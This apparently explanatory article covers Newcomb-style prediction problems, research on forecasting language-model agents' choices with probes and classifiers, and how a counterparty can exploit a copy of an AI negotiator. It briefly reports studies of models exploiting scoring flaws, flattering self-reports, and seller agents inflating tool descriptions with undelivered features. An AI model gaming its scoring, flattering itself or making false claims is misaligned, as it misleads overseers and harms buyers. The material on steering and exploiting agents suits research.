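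The other version swaps the two methods. The predictor can search through all proofs in PA, and the agent can check only ZFC proofs up to the length limit. The agent can no longer follow the predictor's unlimited search, but its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will be right about it. It finds no proof that any choice gives $1,001,000, because getting that amount would require the predictor to be wrong. It finds a proof that taking one box gives $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The agent stops after a limited number of steps, so the predictor can check its whole calculation and fill the box.

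One commenter objected that the agent in the first version can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable and may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves it would get nothing by taking one box.

### Why the two cases differ

The difference is whether a forecast can still be correct once the agent knows it:

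| Problem | Forecast | What an agent that knows the forecast does | Is the forecast right? | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Takes both | No | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | Takes both | Yes | $1,000 |
| Adversarial Offer | B1 | Buys B2 | No | Gains $2 |
| Adversarial Offer | B2 | Buys B1 | No | Gains $2 |
| Adversarial Offer | No purchase | Buys either box | No | Gains $2 |

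In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that knows the forecast always takes both boxes. A predictor can therefore correctly forecast two boxes without much computing power, because the forecast doesn't depend on the details of the agent's reasoning. Replacing CDT with EDT doesn't help, because knowing the forecast is like facing two transparent boxes. Neal notes that supporters of both theories generally recommend taking both boxes in that case, though Yudkowsky and Soares would take one.

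In the Adversarial Offer, if the buyer knows the seller's forecast of his choice, that forecast will be wrong, even if she understands his reasoning perfectly. Her best option is to stop selling to him, in which case he neither gains nor loses anything.

The two problems also differ in whether the players compete for the money. The buyer's gain is the seller's loss, and in games of this kind an extra ability never reduces what a player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows about it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor rewards agents that it expects to take one box, so having more options can leave an agent worse off if the predictor knows about them.

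Soares and Fallenstein describe a game invented by Vladimir Slepnev that shows the same disadvantage without a predictor filling boxes. A human and a powerful artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can't predict the agent but has heard that it is very good at predicting people. She writes 9, expecting it to foresee this, and the agent writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse, and suggest that the human's ignorance gives her something like a first mover's advantage.

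An agent could avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem by adopting a rule to take one box whatever its simulation shows. This works if the weaker predictor can confirm that the agent will follow the rule. The rule would not work in Slepnev's game against a human who doesn't check. If the agent insisted on writing 5 and the human wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing.

The agent should not ignore its simulations as a general rule either, because it would then give up $2 per sale in the Adversarial Offer. Before using a forecast, it has to consider how the other side would act if they expected the agent to use it. The seller in the Adversarial Offer would withdraw her offer, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem would leave the opaque box empty.

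## Can a language model's decision be predicted without running the whole model?

A language model that reasons before it acts may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it names a box. A seller with an exact copy can wait for the copy to finish, but a shortcut that predicted the choice could save her most of that computation. Researchers have tried several. Some require the model's internal activations, and others need only the prompt, a smaller model or a record of earlier behaviour.

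### How a probe is trained

When a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of a few thousand numbers, called the token's activations or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates the probability of a future event, such as the model buying B1.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is s, the estimated probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). To find the weights, the seller gives the model a few thousand offers and saves the activations at a chosen point, often the last token of the prompt. She then lets the model finish and records which box it bought. A program adjusts the weights until the estimated probabilities match these choices as closely as possible, and she tests the probe on offers not used for fitting.

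To forecast a new decision with a probe, a predictor passes the prompt through the model and reads the activations before the model writes anything. She also needs activations to train the probe, so she must have the weights or get help from whoever runs the model. A company that rents out a model could train a probe on its own customers' agents, but an ordinary user usually receives only text.

### Decisions about using a tool

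In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B (about 4 and 9 billion parameters). Their main benchmark, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, each with a user's request and a list of available tools. They built a second benchmark from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixing requests that a listed tool can serve with requests that none can.

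AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen tool call a higher score than a randomly chosen reply without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the models had written any reasoning tokens, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

AUROC then fell to its lowest point about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. A seller who relied on the early prediction would therefore have been right about four times out of five.

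The early signal also seems to help produce the decision. The researchers took the average difference between the activations before tool calls and those before other replies, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. At the strongest setting, this changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A similar vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Someone who can alter a buyer's activations this way could influence the buyer's decisions without predicting them.

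Some of these decisions are easy to guess from the prompt, but the main results don't include a comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt. In When2Call, for example, the list of tools may be empty, which leaves the model nothing to call. The correct answer is a tool call in about 57% of the examples, so always predicting a tool call would be right more than half the time if the models followed the benchmark's answers.

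### Do hidden states add anything to the text?

If a classifier can forecast the choice from the prompt, the seller doesn't need the model's weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a text-only classifier with probes that read the internal activations of a model deciding whether to intervene or hold back. The classifier used word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words. Before the reasoning, when a probe saves the most computation, probes beat the classifier only modestly. Afterwards they beat it by a wide margin, which suggests that part of the decision took shape during the reasoning.

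Most other comparisons are about predicting whether a model will answer correctly, not which of two equal boxes it will take. They still give an idea of how much the hidden states add, but the results differ. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a word-frequency classifier on the same step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a much smaller gap, with 0.81 for the probe and 0.77 or 0.78 for a text classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model went back over a step.

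A stronger text classifier can match a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning about logic puzzles, excluding replies that had already stated an answer. A probe scored 0.758 and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to classify the same text, scored 0.770, but its score fell to 0.523 when he relabelled each reply by the first answer it gave.

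Kirin also found that the probe was partly detecting hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, simple facts about each question, combined with the model's confidence in its own tokens, predicted correctness about as well as the probe (0.681 against 0.683). To remove the effect of difficulty, he compared right and wrong replies to the same question. The probe scored the right reply higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and the word-frequency classifier in 75%.

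Difficulty may also explain much of an earlier result. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used probes on two models with 8 billion parameters to predict, after four reasoning tokens, whether the model would answer correctly. It reports an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. The best baseline, which used the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the reasoning so far, reached an AUROC of 0.59. But half of the 1,500 maths problems were easy and half were hard, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Forecasting "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would therefore have been correct 76.5% of the time for that model. When the two groups were considered separately, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 in one and 0.72 in the other.

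David's probes became less accurate later in the reasoning. He attributes this to the model finishing easy problems sooner, which leaves only hard ones. This can't explain the dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found, because they measured position as a share of each reply's reasoning, so their results at every point include every reply. Their models' early inclinations may really have become less clear once the reasoning began.

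### Forecasting the activations of an unwritten answer

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast the average activation of a model's whole answer, rather than one decision, from the activations produced by reading the prompt. Anyone with probes trained on real answers can apply them to the forecast, so it could serve many purposes.

Researchers had Qwen3.5-9B answer each of 500,000 prompts from public chat logs four times, then trained small networks on the results to predict the average answer activation. The best predictions explained 88% of the variation between prompts (R² = 0.88). The best network explained 72% on a separate collection of instructions to follow, and 76% on a collection of prompts chosen because they had led models to behave oddly.

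An R² of 0.88 doesn't mean that the seller would be right 88% of the time. Much of the variation probably comes from the topic, language and style of the answer, and a reply that chooses B1 may have almost the same average activation as one that chooses B2. When the researchers used the forecasts to predict behaviours such as deception, their main network did better than a classifier that read the prompt's activations directly, but some of the gains were small.

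Two of the methods also forecast how much the answers to a prompt will vary. This is a rough form of mixed-strategy simulation, since it describes the range of likely replies without producing any. The forecast variance was 1.3 to 2 times the observed variance, so a seller who relied on these forecasts would tend to underestimate how predictable a buyer is.

The prompt's activations can come from a different model than the buyer's. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B predicted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B with an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.86 using the newer model's activations. The figures for Google's Gemma 4 12B were 0.82 and 0.85. Training still used answer activations from the newer models. A seller who once had a model's weights could therefore keep predicting its answers after losing access, as long as the owner didn't change the model.

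### Prediction without the weights

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the study closest to a seller's situation, because the researchers had no access to the target agents' weights, prompts or code. They predicted how the agents would act in two games, one about dividing a sum of money and one about the price of an item. Student teams competing for a $2,000 prize had built the 91 target agents from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, adding their own prompts and rules.

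The predictor learned from the games of 13 other AI agents and up to 16 of the target's earlier games. It used the offers so far and the dialogue. It also used the hidden state, but not the answer, of a stand-in model with 1 to 2 billion parameters that read each negotiation. With 16 earlier games, the best version predicted whether the target would accept an offer with an AUROC of 0.83 when dividing money and 0.85 when agreeing a price. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model prompted to make the same forecast directly, scored 0.77 and 0.79.

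The target's earlier games were more useful for predicting its decisions when dividing money than when agreeing a price. With no earlier games, the AUROC was about 0.67 for dividing money but already about 0.81 for agreeing a price. The method could also forecast the target's next offer, with a typical error of $473 on a $10,000 split.

A simple formula can sometimes predict a language model's decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), a weighted sum of the options' attributes matched the model's choice about 80% of the time.

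A formula like this can fail in situations that differ from its training data. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) tests one as a replacement for the 1,700 model calls needed to run 17 agents for 100 steps. At each step an agent could hold back, stay as it was or move ahead. In one version, the formula correctly predicted that agents would stay as they were when the group was spread out symmetrically, but it predicted the same for other patterns in which agents run by the real model did not.

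A model's behaviour can also be predicted from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured twelve model configurations on nine behavioural tests, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. Across situations, a model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with the average behaviour of the other models. The correlation was 0.89 in a test of whether models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, but −0.09 in one test of whether agents follow a company's policies, where models differ more from one another. Foster found that models also differ in how strongly they favour the first-named of two actions, so another company's model may be a poor guide to which box a buyer takes.

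Blandfort and Pawar also tried observing the model itself in newly written scenarios of the same kind. This method took the most computation of those they tried, and the correlation was only 0.14. A seller who rehearses an offer should therefore use the exact wording she plans to use in the sale.

### Asking the model what it would do

A seller could ask the buyer's model which box it would choose, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that its answer would be a poor guide. When they described a situation and asked a model how often it would behave in a certain way, its answers had a correlation of 0.04 with its actual behaviour. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the correlation was 0.28 when they asked the same model about capable AI agents in general instead of about itself.

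A record of the model's past behaviour was more useful to a different model than to the model itself for predicting what the model would do. The correlation was 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 read the record and 0.19 when the model read its own. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". On tests where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

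Earlier studies were more encouraging about some kinds of self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Laine and colleagues in which models including GPT-4 were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two rules applied equally well, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use. That case is more like a choice between two boxes at the same price. Binder and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same model.

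Blandfort and Pawar confirm that fine-tuning can improve a model's self-prediction for the behaviour used in training, but it also changes that behaviour, so the fine-tuned model's predictions partly describe the original model. This change would not matter to a seller who fine-tunes a copy, because the buyer is still running the original. However, the improvement didn't carry over widely to other behaviours, so she would have to train the copy on offers like her own.

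### What a forecast costs

The amount of arithmetic needed to run a language model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters. The table compares each method with a full run, assuming a 300-token offer and a buyer that writes either 500 or 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The 500-token figure is within the range of averages for the models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested.

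| Method | Cost if the buyer writes 500 tokens | Cost if he writes 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full run of the buyer's model | 100% | 100% |
| Probe or activation forecast before the reasoning | about 38% | about 6% |
| Stand-in a tenth of the size, reading only the offer | about 4% | about 0.6% |
| Asking the model for a forecast without reasoning | about 38% | about 6% |
| Asking the model for a forecast with similar reasoning | about 100% | about 100% |
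| Formula or word-frequency classifier | almost nothing | almost nothing |

A probe reduces running time even more than it reduces computation, because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once but must write its reasoning one token at a time. Smaller models have also worked as stand-ins for some purposes. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters helped to evaluate one ten times larger. But that evaluation estimated overall performance, and a seller needs to predict individual choices.

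These figures leave out preparation. The forecasts by He and Jiralerspong relied on two million complete answers, and their whole project took about 1,300 GPU-hours. A probe for a single decision needs far fewer examples, perhaps a few thousand.

Saving computation is rarely a good enough reason to accept a less accurate forecast. Suppose a full run costs one cent and predicts perfectly, while a probe costs 0.4 cents and is right 80% of the time. With two boxes at $1 each, the seller can earn up to 99 cents per sale with the full run and 59.6 cents with the probe. The probe earns more only if a box costs less than 1.5 cents. Shortcuts are more useful to a seller who lacks the whole model or the time to run it.

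### What these accuracies are worth to a seller

To estimate a seller's profit from an AUROC, it first has to be converted to an accuracy. If the two outcomes are equally common and the predictor's scores for each follow normal curves of the same width, the accuracy is

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. David's published figures fit this well, since the formula turns an AUROC of 0.84 into an accuracy of 76%. With two boxes and free forecasts, the seller can then earn at most 2q − 1 dollars per dollar of sales.

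| Predictor | Published result | Accuracy | Most a seller could earn per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues, probe before the reasoning | Over 80% agreement with the final reading | about 80% | 60 cents |
| *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, weighted sum | 80% agreement | 80% | 60 cents |
| Shapira and colleagues, agreeing a price | AUROC 0.85 | 77% | 54 cents |
| David, probe after four reasoning tokens | 76% accuracy | 76% | 52 cents |
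| Shapira and colleagues, dividing money | AUROC 0.83 | 75% | 50 cents |
| Kirin, fine-tuned text reader | AUROC 0.77 | 70% | 40 cents |
| Kirin, probe on 48 tokens of reasoning | AUROC 0.76 | 69% | 38 cents |

These are upper bounds on what a seller could earn in an Adversarial Offer with the published accuracies. A seller who trained a predictor on real purchases, or ran the whole model, might do better.

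One reason is that a forecaster's accuracy can look high just because one outcome is common. When Kirin gave his model enough room to finish a set of school maths problems, 94% of its readable answers were correct, so a forecaster who always said "correct" would have been equally accurate, which converts to 88 cents per dollar. A seller cannot count on such a lopsided split in the Adversarial Offer, because neither box is the correct answer.

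Also, none of the models in these studies was trying to avoid being predicted. A request for the weather largely determines whether a model should call a weather tool. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied did have opponents and a prize to win, but a good offer is still more attractive than a bad one, and the predictor could see the offers. Two boxes at the same price give a predictor no such information. When the researchers removed the structured information about the game, the AUROC for predicting agreement on a price fell from 0.83 to 0.62 with one of the stand-in models. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to an accuracy of about 58% and a profit of 16 cents.

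Long reasoning can also change the decision. Up to a fifth of the early readings by Esakkiraja and colleagues disagreed with the final ones, even though the models had no reason to reverse their first inclination. A causal buyer who keeps reconsidering does have a reason, and a probe trained on ordinary decisions would miss his change of mind. A probe trained on real purchases might learn to predict it if the buyer's reasoning usually ends the same way.

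Finally, the buyer's owner could also forecast the agent's choice with little compute, by training a similar probe on the same model and letting the agent consult it before buying. If the two probes agreed 90% of the time and the agent always bought the box its own probe did not predict, the seller would be right in only 10% of sales and would lose about 80 cents per dollar.

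## What does a counterparty gain by running a copy of an AI negotiator?

When two parties haggle over a price, the seller would most like to know the buyer's reservation price, the highest price the buyer would accept. People try to hide theirs, and a software agent can do the same in conversation, but a seller who can run a copy of the agent can find its limit by testing offers on the copy.

### Finding the limit in ten runs

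Suppose a company sends an agent to buy a machine that is worth $700 to the company, and instructs it to accept any price up to that amount. The machine costs the seller $400. A sale creates a surplus of $300, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $550, each side gains $150.

The seller has a copy of the agent, including its instructions. In each run she offers the machine to the copy at one price, notes whether it accepts, and resets it. She assumes that the agent's limit is a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,024, and she always tries the price that halves the remaining possibilities.

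| Run | Price tried | Does the copy accept? | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | Yes | $513 to $1,024 |
| 2 | $769 | No | $513 to $768 |
| 3 | $641 | Yes | $641 to $768 |
| 4 | $705 | No | $641 to $704 |
| 5 | $673 | Yes | $673 to $704 |
| 6 | $689 | Yes | $689 to $704 |
| 7 | $697 | Yes | $697 to $704 |
| 8 | $701 | No | $697 to $700 |
| 9 | $699 | Yes | $699 to $700 |
| 10 | $700 | Yes | $700 |

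Ten runs are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and doubling the range would take only one more run. She then asks the real agent for $699. It accepts, because gaining $1 is better than getting no deal. Its gain falls from $150 to $1, and hers rises from $150 to $299.

The counterparty could test one offer after another on the copy because it forgot each offer when she reset it. She could not have done this with the real agent, because its first yes would have closed the sale at $513.

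A language model may not give the same answer every time, so a counterparty who tests a copy once at each of ten prices may misjudge the negotiator's limit. If each answer is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. If she runs the copy three times at each price and takes the majority answer, she finds the limit about 93% of the time, using 30 runs in total.

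### Why this is not an Adversarial Offer

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money on average by buying a box, so he would have done better to decline. The agent that pays $699 still gains a dollar, though it might have got a lower price from a seller who knew less.

The method also works whatever decision theory the agent follows. Buying a $700 machine for $699 causes a gain of a dollar, so CDT recommends it. Buying is also evidence of that gain, so EDT recommends it too. An EDT buyer avoids being exploited by the Adversarial Offer by declining it, but declining here would cost the buyer a dollar.

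A box buyer who learns the seller's forecast can make it wrong by buying the other box. An AI negotiator that will pay at most $700 gains nothing by learning that the seller knows this limit, because buying at $699 is still better than no deal.

### Committing to a lower limit

The agent does badly because it accepts any price that leaves the company a gain, and the seller can learn this by running the copy. Suppose its owner instead makes it refuse any price above $500, even though the machine is worth $700 to the company. The seller's copy then accepts $500 and refuses $501, so $500 is the most she can get.

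| Highest price the agent accepts | Seller's best price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $699 | $299 | $1 |
| $550 | $550 | $150 | $150 |
| $500 | $500 | $100 | $200 |
| $401 | $401 | $1 | $299 |
| $399 | No sale | $0 | $0 |

The copy now helps the buyer. A person who calls $500 his final offer may be bluffing, but the seller can run the copy as often as she likes to check that the agent refuses to pay more. This works only if the refusal is final. If she expects the owner to step in and approve $650, she will hold out for that.

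A low limit is risky when the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $300 to $600. With a limit of $401, the agent gains $299 about a third of the time, or $101 on average. With a limit of $500, it gains $200 two-thirds of the time, or $133 on average, the most any fixed limit can achieve. In the other third of cases, the two sides miss a sale that would have benefited both.

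The agent could also refuse high prices only some of the time. Suppose it always accepts $550 or less and accepts a higher price p with a probability slightly below 150/(p − 400). It then accepts $699 just under half the time, so the seller expects to gain less than $150 by asking $699, compared with $150 by asking $550. This works only if she cannot reproduce the agent's random draws. Otherwise, she will ask for more whenever she sees that the agent is about to accept.

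The seller can commit too. If her agent never sells below $600 and the buyer's never pays more than $500, they don't trade. Game theory can address whether it is worth paying to run a copy of an agent that may have committed itself.

### Does knowing the other side improve the result?

In experiments with language models, negotiators have known less about the other side than a copy would reveal. The experiment closest to the machine example is in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It had 13 models bargain over a single price against a computer program whose reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price was acceptable to both sides. Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus and GPT-4o-mini,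 a much older and smaller model, captured 19%.

The researchers also computed a near-optimal strategy from the program's rules and measured how far each model fell short of it. Next, they gave the models the exact probability of each hidden trait, given the conversation so far, and then the traits themselves. The table shows how much of each model's shortfall each step removed.

| Model | Exact probabilities | Hidden traits revealed | Shortfall that remained |
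|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | about −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | about 8% | 98% |

With the traits revealed, Opus 4.7 did better than the computed strategy, which was only approximate. Knowing the other side's limit helped the strong models a lot but barely helped GPT-4o-mini. Better guesses about the limit helped much less than knowing it, and a seller who can run a copy of the other side's negotiator doesn't have to guess.

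Knowing what the other side cares about is less useful. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms, and in some conditions the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, scored from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

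When only the seller had the list, her score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's drop could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. When only the buyer had the list, his score rose by 0.016, about one standard error.

The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the list. They usually named the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers then conceded what buyers wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. When the researchers required both sides to plan a trade before each offer, informed negotiators failed to reach a deal 20% of the time, up from 13%.

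In one experiment the informed side learned a reservation price, and in the other it learned a list of priorities. A negotiator can use a reservation price directly to decide how much to ask for, but a list of priorities is useful only to one who can trade one term against another. A seller with a copy doesn't need that skill to haggle over a single price, because the ten-step search is a few lines of ordinary code.

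In longer negotiations, a seller could use the copy to see how each possible reply would turn out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this without a real copy in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. The same two parties negotiated repeatedly. In one game, a seller with a cost of $43 and a buyer with a budget of $63 had up to ten turns. Before each reply, the agent came up with five strategies, played each one out to the end against a stand-in for its opponent, and used the one that earned the most. The stand-in was a language model that knew the rules and the earlier negotiations but not the opponent's private instructions.

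The table shows how many more points three models scored on the paper's reward scale than when they negotiated unaided. Their opponents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the middle column, a model prompted as a judge picked the best of several replies without simulating what would follow.

| Model and role | Judging prompt | Simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +2.8 |
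| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +14.7 |

These figures are averages over ten runs, with margins of error of about 1.5 to 3 points. Simulation helped in every row, but for Claude and Qwen3 as sellers it was barely better than the judging prompt. The stand-in became more accurate as the history grew. The method also worked when the seller's cost changed from one negotiation to the next, so the agent had learned how its opponent bargained, not just one number.

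A simpler way to learn from past deals is to have a coach read the transcripts. In *NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025), two GPT-4o agents negotiated the price of a laptop 20 times, and a coach added one line of strategy to an agent's instructions after each negotiation. Coaching helped the buyer more than the seller. When negotiations could last only ten turns, coaching the seller alone led to many failed deals.

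Knowing the buyer is also less useful when other sellers are competing for the same buyer. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports on a simulated freight market in which nine negotiating programs played both shippers and carriers. Every shipper bargained with every carrier for up to 12 turns, and a matching procedure then kept at most one deal per shipper and per carrier. Among the carriers, two programs that estimate the shipper's limit from the shipper's offers earned an average of $80 and $84 per negotiation, while a rule-based program that does not lost $46. The programs differed in other ways, so the estimates may not explain the whole gap. Among the shippers, the same rule-based program did about as well as the two that estimate limits.

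Another program sampled 24 guesses at the other side's limit before each offer. As a carrier, it secured a shipper 69% of the time in a balanced market but only 23% of the time when shippers were scarce. The researchers attribute the drop to its having no model of rival carriers. Likewise, a seller who asks $699 because she knows the agent's limit will lose the sale if another seller offers the machine for $600.

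Nine open-weight language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters also competed. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. These were older models running on a single workstation, so the result may not apply to the best current ones.

### Tuning an offer to a known buyer

Online sellers often compete through product descriptions instead of haggling, and they can test a description on the model that will read it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers showed a buyer model (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash) a mock shopping page 200 times, with eight products in shuffled positions, and recorded how often it bought each one. They then gave these figures to a second model and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal more to that buyer, without inventing features. With 200 trials,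 a seller can measure a product's share of purchases to within a few percentage points, and she can run them on any model the public can use.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, studied what happens when every seller does something similar. On each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, ten real data tools competed to answer 360 questions, such as a product's bestseller rank. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, acted as buyers and chose a tool from its description alone. Each tool had a seller agent, instructed only to get its tool chosen more often. In each round, the seller agent saw every description and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and could then rewrite its own tool's description. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would have succeeded.

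With all five seller models, the tool descriptions claimed more and more features, including some that the tools mostly failed to deliver. With four of the models, buyers still succeeded about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied each other until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and often chose by position in the list. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

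These sellers had one attempt per round and saw only the previous round's totals. A seller with a copy of the buyer could try hundreds of descriptions before publishing one. The harm to the buyer can also be greater than in the machine example, because a tool that can't answer the question is worthless to him.

### What a seller can learn without a copy

Sometimes the buyer's agent gives away its limit without the seller having to run a copy. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a transcript in which an untrained agent with a budget of $56 agrees to pay exactly $56 for an item that cost the seller $23.24. The agent hardly bargained, so the seller got the whole surplus.

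The way an agent shops can also reveal how much its customer would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model buy headphones for customers with six spending limits between $50 and $500. In one condition, the agent had a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but not the limit. In the other, it was given the exact limit and told to keep it secret. A second model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the limit.

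An extra $100 in the customer's limit raised the estimate by an average of $100 with the descriptions, but only $21 with the secret budgets. The typical error was $48 with the descriptions and $92 with the secret budgets. Removing every mention of the customer's job or lifestyle from the transcripts did little to hide the limit, because the agent's questions still revealed clues about the customer. An owner who wants to hide his limit may therefore do better to give the agent a number and little else.

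Sellers can also learn by watching how buyers react to prices. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers with different hidden budgets all had to open with low bids. When only one kept raising his offer, a trained seller spent its remaining messages on him and sold to him, and he turned out to have the highest budget. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained seller captured more of the list-price margin than GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which closed many deals but at lower prices.

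A seller can search for a price limit without a copy by raising the price a little each round, but this is slow. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models that could see past prices sold electricity to their neighbours, who could otherwise buy it from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Prices rose throughout the simulation, and the buyers' share of the gains kept shrinking.

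### A copy of the model is not a copy of the agent

Many people can run the language model inside a buyer's agent, because its developer has published the weights or sells access to it. The deployed agent also has private instructions, a memory of earlier dealings, tools and often some ordinary code. A seller who copies only the model may therefore miss the information she wants. In the machine example, the $700 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, so running the model alone won't reveal it.

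A rough estimate of a buyer's limit is much less useful than an exact one, because a seller who asks too much loses the sale. Suppose buyers' limits average $700, every limit in the range is equally likely, and the seller makes a single offer. The table shows her best price for different amounts of uncertainty.

| What the seller knows about the limit | Best price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
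|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | $1 below it | 100% | $299 | $1 |
| Within $50 | $650 | 100% | $250 | $50 |
| Within $150 | $625 | 75% | $169 | $84 |
| Within $300 | $700 | 50% | $150 | $75 |

If the seller can estimate the buyer's limit to within $50, she gains about 84% of what she would gain with an exact copy. An estimate to within $150 gains her only $19 more than knowing that the limit lies between $400 and $1,000.

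Instructions also change how a model bargains. Liu and colleagues gave one model seven sets of instructions, such as to act desperate, to return cooperation in kind, or to reject unfair offers even if that left it worse off. They had every version play every other, and no version was best against all opponents. A model that accepts $699 without special instructions might refuse the same price if its owner told it to insist on fairness, and the seller would then lose $299.

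There seems to be no published test of how much worse a seller's forecasts become when it has the model but not the rest of the agent. Some earlier results suggest that the loss of accuracy could be large. In tests by Blandfort and Pawar, a model's behaviour in newly written scenarios poorly predicted its behaviour in the original ones. Shapira and colleagues studied agents that all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, yet records of an agent's own earlier games still improved the forecasts. The records helped much more when agents were dividing money than when they were agreeing a price, so an agent's particular details matter more in some negotiations than in others.

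A complete copy can go out of date if the agent has memory. In the experiment by Mangla and colleagues, the coached agent's instructions changed after every negotiation, so a copy from last week would lack this week's strategy. A copy can also mispredict the agent if it lacks the agent's tools or other deals. In the freight market that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues built, one program concedes up to 50% faster when its other negotiations are going badly. A seller who rehearsed with a copy that had no other negotiations open would misjudge how far the program would concede. An agent that can look up prices might find the machine elsewhere for $620 and refuse the $699 its copy had accepted.

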